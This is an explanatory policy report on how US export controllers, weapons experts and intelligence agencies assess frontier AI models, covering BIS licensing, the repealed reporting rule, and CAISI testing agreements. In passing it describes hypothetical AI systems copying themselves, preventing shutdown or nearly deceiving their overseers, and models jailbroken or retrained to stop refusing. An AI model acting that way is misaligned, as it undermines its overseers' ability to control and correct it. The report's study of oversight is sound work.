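# How Governments Assess National Security Risks from Frontier AI Companies: Export Controllers, Weapons Experts and Intelligence Agencies

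## Who controls technology and who understands the danger

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Governments that assess these models for national security risk want to know whether a model would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or break into computer systems. AI companies run many of the tests for these risks themselves before releasing a model. Officials must then decide how far to trust the results, what to test again and whether to restrict the model.

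In the United States, the officials who can restrict a model and the officials who understand weapons and hacking mostly work in different departments. The legal power has rested largely with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The specialists work for the energy, defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Congress expected the two groups to cooperate. The export control statute, reproduced on GovInfo, requires the President to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, including for advice on which specific threats the controls should address.

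### How an export licence works

The exporter does the first part of the assessment. According to BIS's *Part 732*, which explains companies' duties under the export regulations, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons project.

The exporter classifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items. A company may do this itself, but it is responsible for any mistakes. It may also ask BIS, whose *Part 748* calls for "precise technical specifications" and the company's own suggested classification. Each entry gives reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart,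 where an X means that the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. Items with no entry can still need a licence if the buyer, use or country is prohibited. BIS says that a relatively small share of exports require a licence application.

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS and names every party to the transaction. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the bureau checks the classification, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days it approves the application, gives notice that it intends to refuse it, sends it back or refers it to other departments. The Defense Department mainly reviews items controlled for national security and regional stability, and the Energy Department reviews nuclear items. The State Department covers the widest range, from missile technology to sanctions. It also chairs groups of specialists on particular dangers, including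 one for nuclear exports and one, known as the Shield, for chemical and biological exports.

The reviewing departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and BIS treats silence as consent. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, and a department that objects can appeal through two higher boards to the President. The regulations limit the whole process to 90 days, not counting time spent on some steps, such as checks on the buyer. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023. Reviewing officials told GAO that they lacked easy access to everything BIS knew about the parties.

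BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An engineer in California who hands controlled plans to a foreign colleague may therefore need the same licence as for sending them to the colleague's home country. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If someone has more than one foreign nationality, BIS generally goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

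### A milling machine and a model

This procedure suits milling machines well. The Control List, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, covers machines that can move five or more axes together and return to the same position very precisely. For an axis less than a metre long, the threshold is 0.9 micrometres. An international standard specifies how to measure this repeatability, and a builder can average the results from five machines to state one value for the whole product line, so the exporter has the repeatability figure before the sale. The buyer is identifiable, and Energy Department specialists can ask whether that kind of factory has a civilian use for such precision. Officials can also visit the buyer before or after the machine ships. They made 1,509 such checks in 2023, according to GAO.

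An AI model has no comparable specification sheet. Its developer learns what it can do by testing it after training, and some abilities go unnoticed for a while. This concern helped motivate *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a government reporting system and draws on interviews with 66 experts. Several of them doubted that existing tests captured the risks they feared. Interviewees also pointed out that a test built for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's, whereas any two milling machines can be measured the same way.

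BIS wrote one numerical test for models. A paragraph of its regulations let a company confirm that its model fell outside a planned control entry by counting the computing operations used in training. The model fell outside the entry if it had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best one already published. The bureau rescinded the underlying rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay about a model from the AI company Anthropic, although the paragraph was still in the regulations that August. Training computation is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

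Deciding who receives the item is no easier. Most users send a model prompts over the internet and get back replies, while the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) stay on the company's computers. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as an export. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and a user who sees neither weights nor source code has hardly received the technology. The likely counter-argument rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers.

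Even if access to a model counts as an export, a company with millions of customers cannot examine each one the way the seller of a machine can. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

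Export controls can do little about models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Published software mostly falls outside the export regulations, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that developers cannot recall weights once they are published. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that controls on open models do little about people who misuse them inside the United States. The same limit applies to any licence that depends on a foreign recipient.

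### Where the knowledge sits

BIS licensing officers know the control list and the trade in the goods on it. Judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a software flaw is dangerous takes different training, and the people with that training are spread across the government.

| Subject | Main agencies | What they can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons; the national laboratories | Secret weapons knowledge and classified facilities for testing models |
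| Chemical and biological weapons | Defense; Health and Human Services; Homeland Security | Laboratories that can check a result by experiment; expertise in disease and emergency response |
| Hacking | National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Knowledge of attack methods at the NSA; contacts with the operators of power grids and other critical systems at CISA |
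| Adversaries | The intelligence agencies | Reporting on which states and groups want a weapon and what they already have |

The nuclear specialists are the hardest to replace. A tester without access to secrets may be unable to tell a correct weapon design from a plausible but wrong one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also warns that a person who prompts a model into producing nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties for receiving them, though the law on this point is untested. This gives outside researchers a reason not to run the test and companies a reason to leave it to the NNSA.

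No single agency is responsible for biological risks from AI. In one scenario from the same proposal, academic researchers discover that a design tool can produce workable viruses. The Department of Defense or Health and Human Services takes the lead and repeats the finding in a military laboratory. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Homeland Security's office for weapons of mass destruction and non-proliferation staff at the State Department also take part. Agencies' responsibilities overlap as well. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Energy Department to build tests for biological and chemical hazards as well as nuclear ones.

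The NSA had a role in export control before chatbots became a security concern. When a company asks for a classification of encryption software, a coordinator at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, reviews the request under BIS's rules. This is a small precedent for having technical specialists advise the licensing office, although with encryption the specialists and exporters at least agreed on what the item was.

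Commerce also has its own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the standards institute NIST. CAISI's staff know how to test models, but they depend on other agencies for secret information about weapons and adversaries.

### Four questions about a model

An assessment has to establish what a model can do, what it adds to the tools people already have, how well its safeguards hold, and who would misuse it. Public debate often treats these as one question. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models frequently showed more biological expertise than human experts. This finding is about capability and doesn't establish whether an amateur with such a model would get further towards a weapon than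 an amateur without one. The same expertise could also help a laboratory develop a new treatment.

Uplift is the usual term for how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. It varies with the person's expertise, since a beginner may gain a great deal from an explanation that a trained chemist does not need, and it shrinks once a similar model is free to download. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group and someone who knows at which step of the task people usually fail.

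Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests or the model's replies. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past some of these measures. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a safeguard that works well on the company's own service may protect very little once the weights are published.

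A hypothetical model, here called Larch, shows how the answers can conflict. Virologists ask Larch about failed experiments and find its advice better than that of most colleagues. Its developers then give two groups of untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. One group uses Larch, and the other uses a search engine and an older free model. Both groups get stuck because nobody can keep the cell cultures alive. Testers also spend weeks trying to bypass Larch's biology classifier and fail. On this evidence, Larch is highly capable in biology but gives beginners little uplift. A biodefence specialist might object that the volunteers were the wrong people to study, because a trained microbiologist would have kept the cultures alive.

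The situation is reversed in hacking. Larch takes hours to find unknown flaws in the software that runs water pumps, a task that would take a skilled team weeks, and a tester finds a jailbreak in an afternoon. The NSA could say whether existing attack tools already do as much. CISA could find out how many waterworks run the software and how soon they could repair it. Intelligence officers might then report that one hostile state is already inside those networks and would gain little from Larch, while a criminal gang that has tried to extort water companies has lacked only the skill. CAISI or the company could measure how reliably the jailbreak works but would not know about the gang.

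BIS would have to base an export decision on this evidence, but each part of it suggests a different decision. A licence requirement aimed at the hostile state would miss the gang, which has the most to gain, if it operates from Ohio. Holding the model back would prevent the waterworks from using it to find their own flaws. Delaying release by some weeks, with early access for the people who repair the software, might do more good than either, but the ordinary licensing procedure doesn't provide for this.

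### Misuse, theft and the model's own conduct

Larch raised worries about people who use the model through its maker's service. Theft of the weights needs different remedies, because the company's refusals, classifiers and user bans would no longer prevent misuse. Export licensing does not stop thieves either, so protection depends on the company's computer security and on what counter-intelligence officers know about likely thieves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that when a dangerous ability is discovered, the government should ask or compel the developer to guard the model more closely.

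The remaining risk comes from the model's own conduct. Some researchers fear that an advanced system could act harmfully in ways no user intended, for instance by copying itself to other computers or preventing its operators from shutting it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. The evidence for the two categories still overlaps, because a model that can break into computers has a skill it would need to escape from the ones it runs on.

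Responsibility for this last risk is the least settled. It involves no foreign buyer, and the harm need not come from a weapon that a specialist agency already studies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found in 2024 that autonomy and deception fitted less clearly within any existing agency's jurisdiction than biology or hacking did. It proposed that a central coordinating office keep such cases until a more suitable agency could take them over.

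## 2023 to 2025: the export-control bureau is asked to watch AI companies

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models. Commerce gave the job to BIS, which licensed exports of goods such as milling machines. Companies now had to send BIS their test results on biological weapons and hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025.

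### What companies had to report

The order covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, even if the models had safeguards. Such tasks included helping non-experts build CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

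According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, these companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses, and what the company had done to improve the results.

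NIST was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report test results on four subjects: non-state groups' use of biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Chemical and nuclear weapons were not on this list. The interim requirement also covered only tests a company had already run, so a company that had never tested a model for biological risks had no results to report.

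Biden set computing-power thresholds to determine who had to report. He told Commerce to revise them as needed, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. BIS proposed slightly different thresholds in 2024.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
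| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Owning or acquiring a computing cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second, connections over 100 gigabits per second, all in one data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, connections over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition. A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at its full theoretical speed, would take 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that set the threshold for a model. Real training is less efficient, so it takes longer.

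BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline.

### The proposed quarterly rule

The survey was a one-time request. BIS proposed a permanent system in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A company would e-mail BIS every quarter if it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would list plans up to 15 October.

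BIS would then send questions on the subjects named in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold.

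The bureau justified the rule as a study of the defence industry. It argued that weapons makers were building AI into their products, so officials needed to know which companies made capable models, how reliable the models were and whether hackers could disable them. Officials also wanted to know about the models' dangerous abilities so that they could prepare for enemies who used them. The proposal gave the bureau no power to delay or block a model, and a company that reported an alarming test result would have met its obligations.

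### Why Commerce turned to BIS

The choice of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed from the law that Biden used, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act allows the President to study whether American industry can support national defence, and to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony for that purpose. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, said the proposed reporting rule would build on the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries.

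The act also bars officials from disclosing what companies tell them in these surveys, unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence. This mattered to companies that would be describing unreleased models and the security around their weights. BIS ran the export controls on advanced AI chips, which supply the computing power in large clusters. Assessing a cluster was therefore much closer to the bureau's normal work than reading a red-team report.

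A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had stretched the act too far and lacked the authority for parts of the order. Earlier presidents had used the act for supply and production crises involving physical goods. But the act expressly allows industry studies, so much of the disagreement is about whether a standing duty to report safety tests counts as a study or amounts to regulation.

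### What commenters proposed

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Such a threshold would miss a company that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted BIS to ask for more. Its main worry was that a model might improve suddenly between reports. If a developer discovered on 16 April that its new model could plan a cyberattack, its next notice would be due on 15 July. If BIS sent its questions that day and the company took the full 30 days to reply, officials would read about the discovery on 14 August, 120 days later. Palisade proposed that companies report within five days any major improvement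 with imminent implications for national defence.

It also proposed that BIS interview company employees every quarter. BIS would choose people from several teams on a staff list and ask them about the models' abilities, their own safety and security concerns, and what they expected to happen next. Employees would have a protected and preferably anonymous way to tell BIS if their company's reports were misleading, and companies would have to confirm that their confidentiality agreements did not prevent this. Companies would also forecast when dangerous abilities might arrive and fill in a short summary that non-experts could understand.

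*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses an imagined emergency to argue for regular government interviews with AI company employees. In the scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold, and tests suggest that it can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to contact. Regular interviews could let officials hear from them before the company had a clear test result to report. The paper compares these interviews to those used in nuclear security and aviation. It also recommends placing government inspectors inside AI companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants, and running emergency drills.

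Palisade proposed that BIS conduct the interviews, while Wasil and colleagues suggested the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in June 2025) or CISA. Interviews would help BIS hear of problems earlier, but they would depend heavily on its staff's technical knowledge, because an interviewer has to recognise an important answer and know what to ask next.

### January 2025: a control on model weights

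BIS published a second measure on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly dealt with chip exports. It also added the first entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Control List, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. A company would need authorisation to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad.

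The rule had large exceptions, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights, even if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. BIS also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad, which would have made theft harder.

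Like the reporting rule, this one relied on computing power and comparisons between models. BIS did not have to decide whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

Neither measure lasted. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the quarterly rule as unfinished that November. Trump then repealed the order behind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists two new industry surveys, on munitions and on chemicals for medicines, but none on AI.

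On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, including its weight control, and told its officials not to enforce it. The department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Formal repeal requires another regulation. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had planned to replace parts of the old rule with something simpler. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world.

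GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May, concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The position had not changed by summer, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), although BIS planned to complete the repeal by the end of September. Model weights therefore had an entry on the Control List, but BIS never enforced it.

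### Did BIS have people who could read an evaluation?

Judging a red-team report is harder than receiving one, because the reader has to know whether the testers tried hard enough, whether the tasks resembled real misuse, and whether a low score means that the model is safe or that the test was poor.

GAO's 2025 review of BIS gives indirect evidence about the bureau's staff. The auditors examined budgets and staffing from fiscal 2013 to 2024 and interviewed officials at BIS and the three departments that review licences. BIS grew from 403 funded posts to 585, but more than half of the new posts went to an office that protects technology supply chains, and most of the rest went to enforcement. The arm that reviews licences and writes the rules grew by only one post, from 217 to 218, while the number of applications it processed each year rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023.

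BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. In March 2024, two months after the AI survey, it wrote a paper asking for more enforcement staff and technical experts, but it did not give GAO the model behind its estimates. The staffing figures show that the licensing staff had little spare time for a new subject, but they count only posts, so they can't be used to work out how many people at BIS could interpret an AI evaluation.

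Many experienced people then left. Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said that the bureau had pushed out experts and lost others through buyouts and resignations. Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026) also described a series of longtime officials leaving. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reported that the bureau had lost almost a fifth of its licensing staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren used a similar figure, 20 per cent, in July 2026, but it refers to the whole Commerce Department.

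New money has gone mainly to enforcement. BIS received an extra $44 million for fiscal 2026 and asked for a further $215 million for 2027, according to Miller & Chevalier. The request would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers, who would investigate violations rather than assess new models.

### Knowledge of weapons and hacking

Biden did not expect BIS to supply this knowledge, since his order gave the Energy Department 270 days to start its own tests for weapons hazards. But the companies' test results went to Commerce. The proposed quarterly reporting rule had no equivalent of the nine-day referral in export licensing, so it did not require BIS to send an alarming biology result to people who understood biology, though BIS could have arranged this informally.

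Even where the specialists have a formal role, BIS has not always kept to what they agreed. Reviewing departments often attach conditions to a licence, for instance to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to China. Defense Department officials told GAO about seven licences from which BIS had removed such conditions after the interagency committee settled a dispute over them. BIS had not consulted the reviewers. It acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licences. It said that in three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in the other two they concerned items or uses outside the application.

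The Defense Department picked the seven cases, so they cannot show how common the practice was among tens of thousands of licences. BIS officials decided alone that the conditions were unnecessary, though they may have been right, and the Defense Department learned of this only when its staff looked up the old licences as precedents. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to take such disagreements to the interagency process instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, because the seven licences had already been through that process. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult reviewers before changing conditions.

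### Secure systems

BIS can handle classified documents, but its systems are poorly connected. It processes applications on an unclassified system and sends them to other departments through a classified one. Its background reports on foreign buyers are on a separate classified website, which few Defense and Energy staff could open. Energy officials did not always know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing a licence simply to trigger the dispute procedure, because BIS would then have to share more of the file.

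The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a simulated attack on three BIS networks. The evaluation ran from May 2024 to April 2025, and BIS proposed to collect AI companies' secrets during that period. The testers started inside the networks, as if they were disloyal employees or intruders who had already broken in, and used advanced hackers' techniques.

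On one network, BIS did not detect the testers even when they tried to set off alarms. The computers they examined there had no software for detecting attacks. On the other two networks, BIS noticed the testers only after about nine days, when they deliberately did something likely to cause an alert. The testers sent more than 100,000 fictitious records, including passport and Social Security numbers, out of the networks, and BIS did not discover this until four days later.

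The testers also worked out the passwords of 847 of 6,638 accounts, 814 of which still had the help desk's default password. When security staff locked them out, the testers phoned the help desk, which gave them an administrator account without checking their identity. Three employees had stored login details for a classified system on an unclassified network, although the accounts were inactive or the passwords had expired.

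Because the testers began inside, the exercise does not show how hard it would be to break in. But in July 2023, hackers based in China broke into Commerce Department e-mail accounts, including some at BIS. A spy who obtained a collection of AI companies' answers would have learned how each company guarded its weights and what dangerous abilities its testers had found. BIS accepted all 13 of the Inspector General's recommendations and said it had begun to fix the problems.

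Even with better network security, BIS would still need the NNSA's specialists and classified facilities to test a model for nuclear weapons knowledge.

### Speed

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the average processing time for export licences had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. The number of applications BIS processed fell by roughly a fifth over the same period, to about 30,500.

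The Bureau of Industry and Security responds in its annual report that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown delayed reviews. The report gives an average of 60 days for 2024. If that figure is right, most of the slowdown happened under Biden, before the departures of 2025.

An average can hide long waits for particular goods. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites semiconductor industry data showing that licences for older chips, and for advanced chips going to allies, took 76 days in the first half of 2025. Exporters surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also reported longer waits and less information about their applications. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry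 survey* (2026), 30 per cent of companies thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timetables, while 47 per cent thought the same of other export control agencies, such as those at Defense and Energy. The companies in these surveys want their licences approved, so they have a reason to complain about delay, but they have dealt with both BIS and its partners and rated the partners higher.

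None of these figures measures how fast BIS could assess an AI model. An urgent case might move faster than a routine application, especially if senior officials took an interest. But if a company finds a dangerous ability shortly before release, even the 38-day average from 2023 may be too slow.

### The case for BIS

BIS can reply that it never needed to employ every specialist, because its industry surveys already combine its legal power to compel answers with other departments' knowledge. The munitions survey is a joint project with the Defense Department, and the chemicals survey is the third in five years that Health and Human Services has sponsored. An AI survey could have worked the same way, with Energy Department scientists and the NSA writing the questions about weapons and hacking, and BIS requiring the companies to answer.

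BIS also has powers that the specialists lack. They can only recommend refusing a licence, and the 2018 export control law makes Commerce solely responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the controls. Staff at the NNSA or the NSA would have been better-informed readers of the reports, but they would still have needed Commerce to restrict an export.

This is a good argument for keeping BIS involved, but a weaker one for letting it control the process. Outside specialists help only if they see the evidence and BIS follows what they agree, and GAO found problems with both. Most of these problems could be fixed without moving the legal power to another department. For example, BIS could refer AI test results to specialists within a fixed number of days and give them the whole file.

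Trump's repeal ended the reporting requirement before BIS could try any of this. BIS kept its general power to require export licences, but by mid-2025 it had no regular reports from AI companies and no control on model weights that it was willing to enforce.

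## 2024 to early 2026: a testing unit that borrows from defence and intelligence

While BIS was writing its reporting rule, the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, was already getting access to unreleased models by asking for it. The Biden administration had set up the institute, later renamed CAISI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. It relied on the defence, energy and intelligence agencies for the secret information and specialist knowledge it lacked.

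### The first agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These voluntary agreements let the institute's staff test the companies' models before release. Elon Musk's company xAI also signed one before Biden left office, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Google's published AI principles mentioned working with governments. Egan, Michaels and Withers could not establish how much information xAI or Google had shared.

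These agreements let government staff run their own tests, whereas BIS's proposed rule would have had companies describe theirs. But the institute could not make a company sign, nor could it stop a release if the results were bad.

### Who was to test for what

On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and divided the work by subject and level of secrecy. The memorandum sets its deadlines in days, and the dates below are calculated from them.

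| Danger | Who was to test | Secrecy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful autonomous behaviour | AI Safety Institute | Unclassified | At least two unreleased models by 22 April 2025 |
| Hacking | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Classified | Ready to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly the NNSA | Both | Ready to test by 21 February 2025; first model by 22 April |
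| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, consulting Defense | Classified | Plan by 22 May 2025; pilot project at Energy by 21 July |

The NNSA was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Its scientists would test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance.

Classified biology tests were to start more slowly. Officials first had to write a plan that included ways to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so a secret government project to test how well an AI model can help make one might look like a breach of that promise.

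Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If the results showed a serious danger to the public, the institute would pass the findings and any recommendations to the developer. But BIS, which could restrict exports, had no role under the testing instructions and so no guarantee of seeing the results.

Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. On his first day in office, Trump repealed the AI order that led to the memorandum, but the division of labour remained. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's mandate is still to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

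### The TRAINS taskforce

The institute needed a regular way to work with these agencies. On 20 November 2024 it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's own AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
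- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members agreed to develop tests together and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The subjects included CBRN weapons, hacking, conventional military capabilities and critical infrastructure. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, though NIST did not name the newcomers. BIS was not listed as a founding member, although it belongs to the same department as the chair.

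NIST's announcement mentions no separate budget for the taskforce. Each member was to contribute its own experts, equipment and other resources.

### The institute becomes CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the renamed unit kept similar duties, according to Executive Gov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*. It would still test models for national security risks, help companies write voluntary standards and develop tests with other agencies.

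The emphasis did change. Biden had also wanted the institute to look at discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. CAISI's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and it lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not list harmful autonomous behaviour, which Biden had named, and it mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. CAISI also has to compare American models with foreign ones and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

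The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more to do. Egan and colleagues summarise the main tasks as testing frontier models for weapons and other security risks with the relevant agencies, examining Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, and writing security standards for data centres. In December 2025 CAISI was recruiting experts to help with seventeen tasks under the plan, according to Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The plan also called for new links between the intelligence agencies and BIS on export controls. Egan and colleagues approved of the proposed information sharing but pointed out that the plan had no procedure for changing policy quickly if a model turned out to be dangerous.

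In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. CAISI renegotiated both companies' agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This shows that companies were willing to let CAISI test their models, but the number of evaluations doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results.

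The unit changed its name again after Trump ordered the government on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November it asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

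### How a borrowed test works

NIST describes the procedure only in outline. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

Suppose CAISI's biologists ask the public version of Larch for help with a dangerous virus, and it refuses. They learn something about its safeguards, but not what help a thief could get by stealing the weights and retraining the model to stop refusing. If the company supplies a version that answers, they can judge the answers. They still need the public version to test how easily an ordinary user could get past the refusals.

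CAISI's hacking specialists can also have Larch attack a practice network. They need someone from the NSA to find out whether Larch's methods improve on those that hostile states already use. Government agencies often lend staff through a detail, a temporary posting in which the employee remains employed by the home agency. The NSA specialist would bring a security clearance and knowledge of real attacks, and would return knowing more about AI models. CAISI also takes on guest researchers and works with non-profit organisations.

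To compare Larch's attack with a classified one, the specialist has to work in a secure room on computers cut off from the internet, because officials cannot type a classified question into a service running on the company's ordinary machines. The company must either copy Larch's weights into a government facility or run Larch on computers approved for classified information. For nuclear tests, Biden told the Energy Department to work out the technical and legal means of transferring companies' models quickly and securely.

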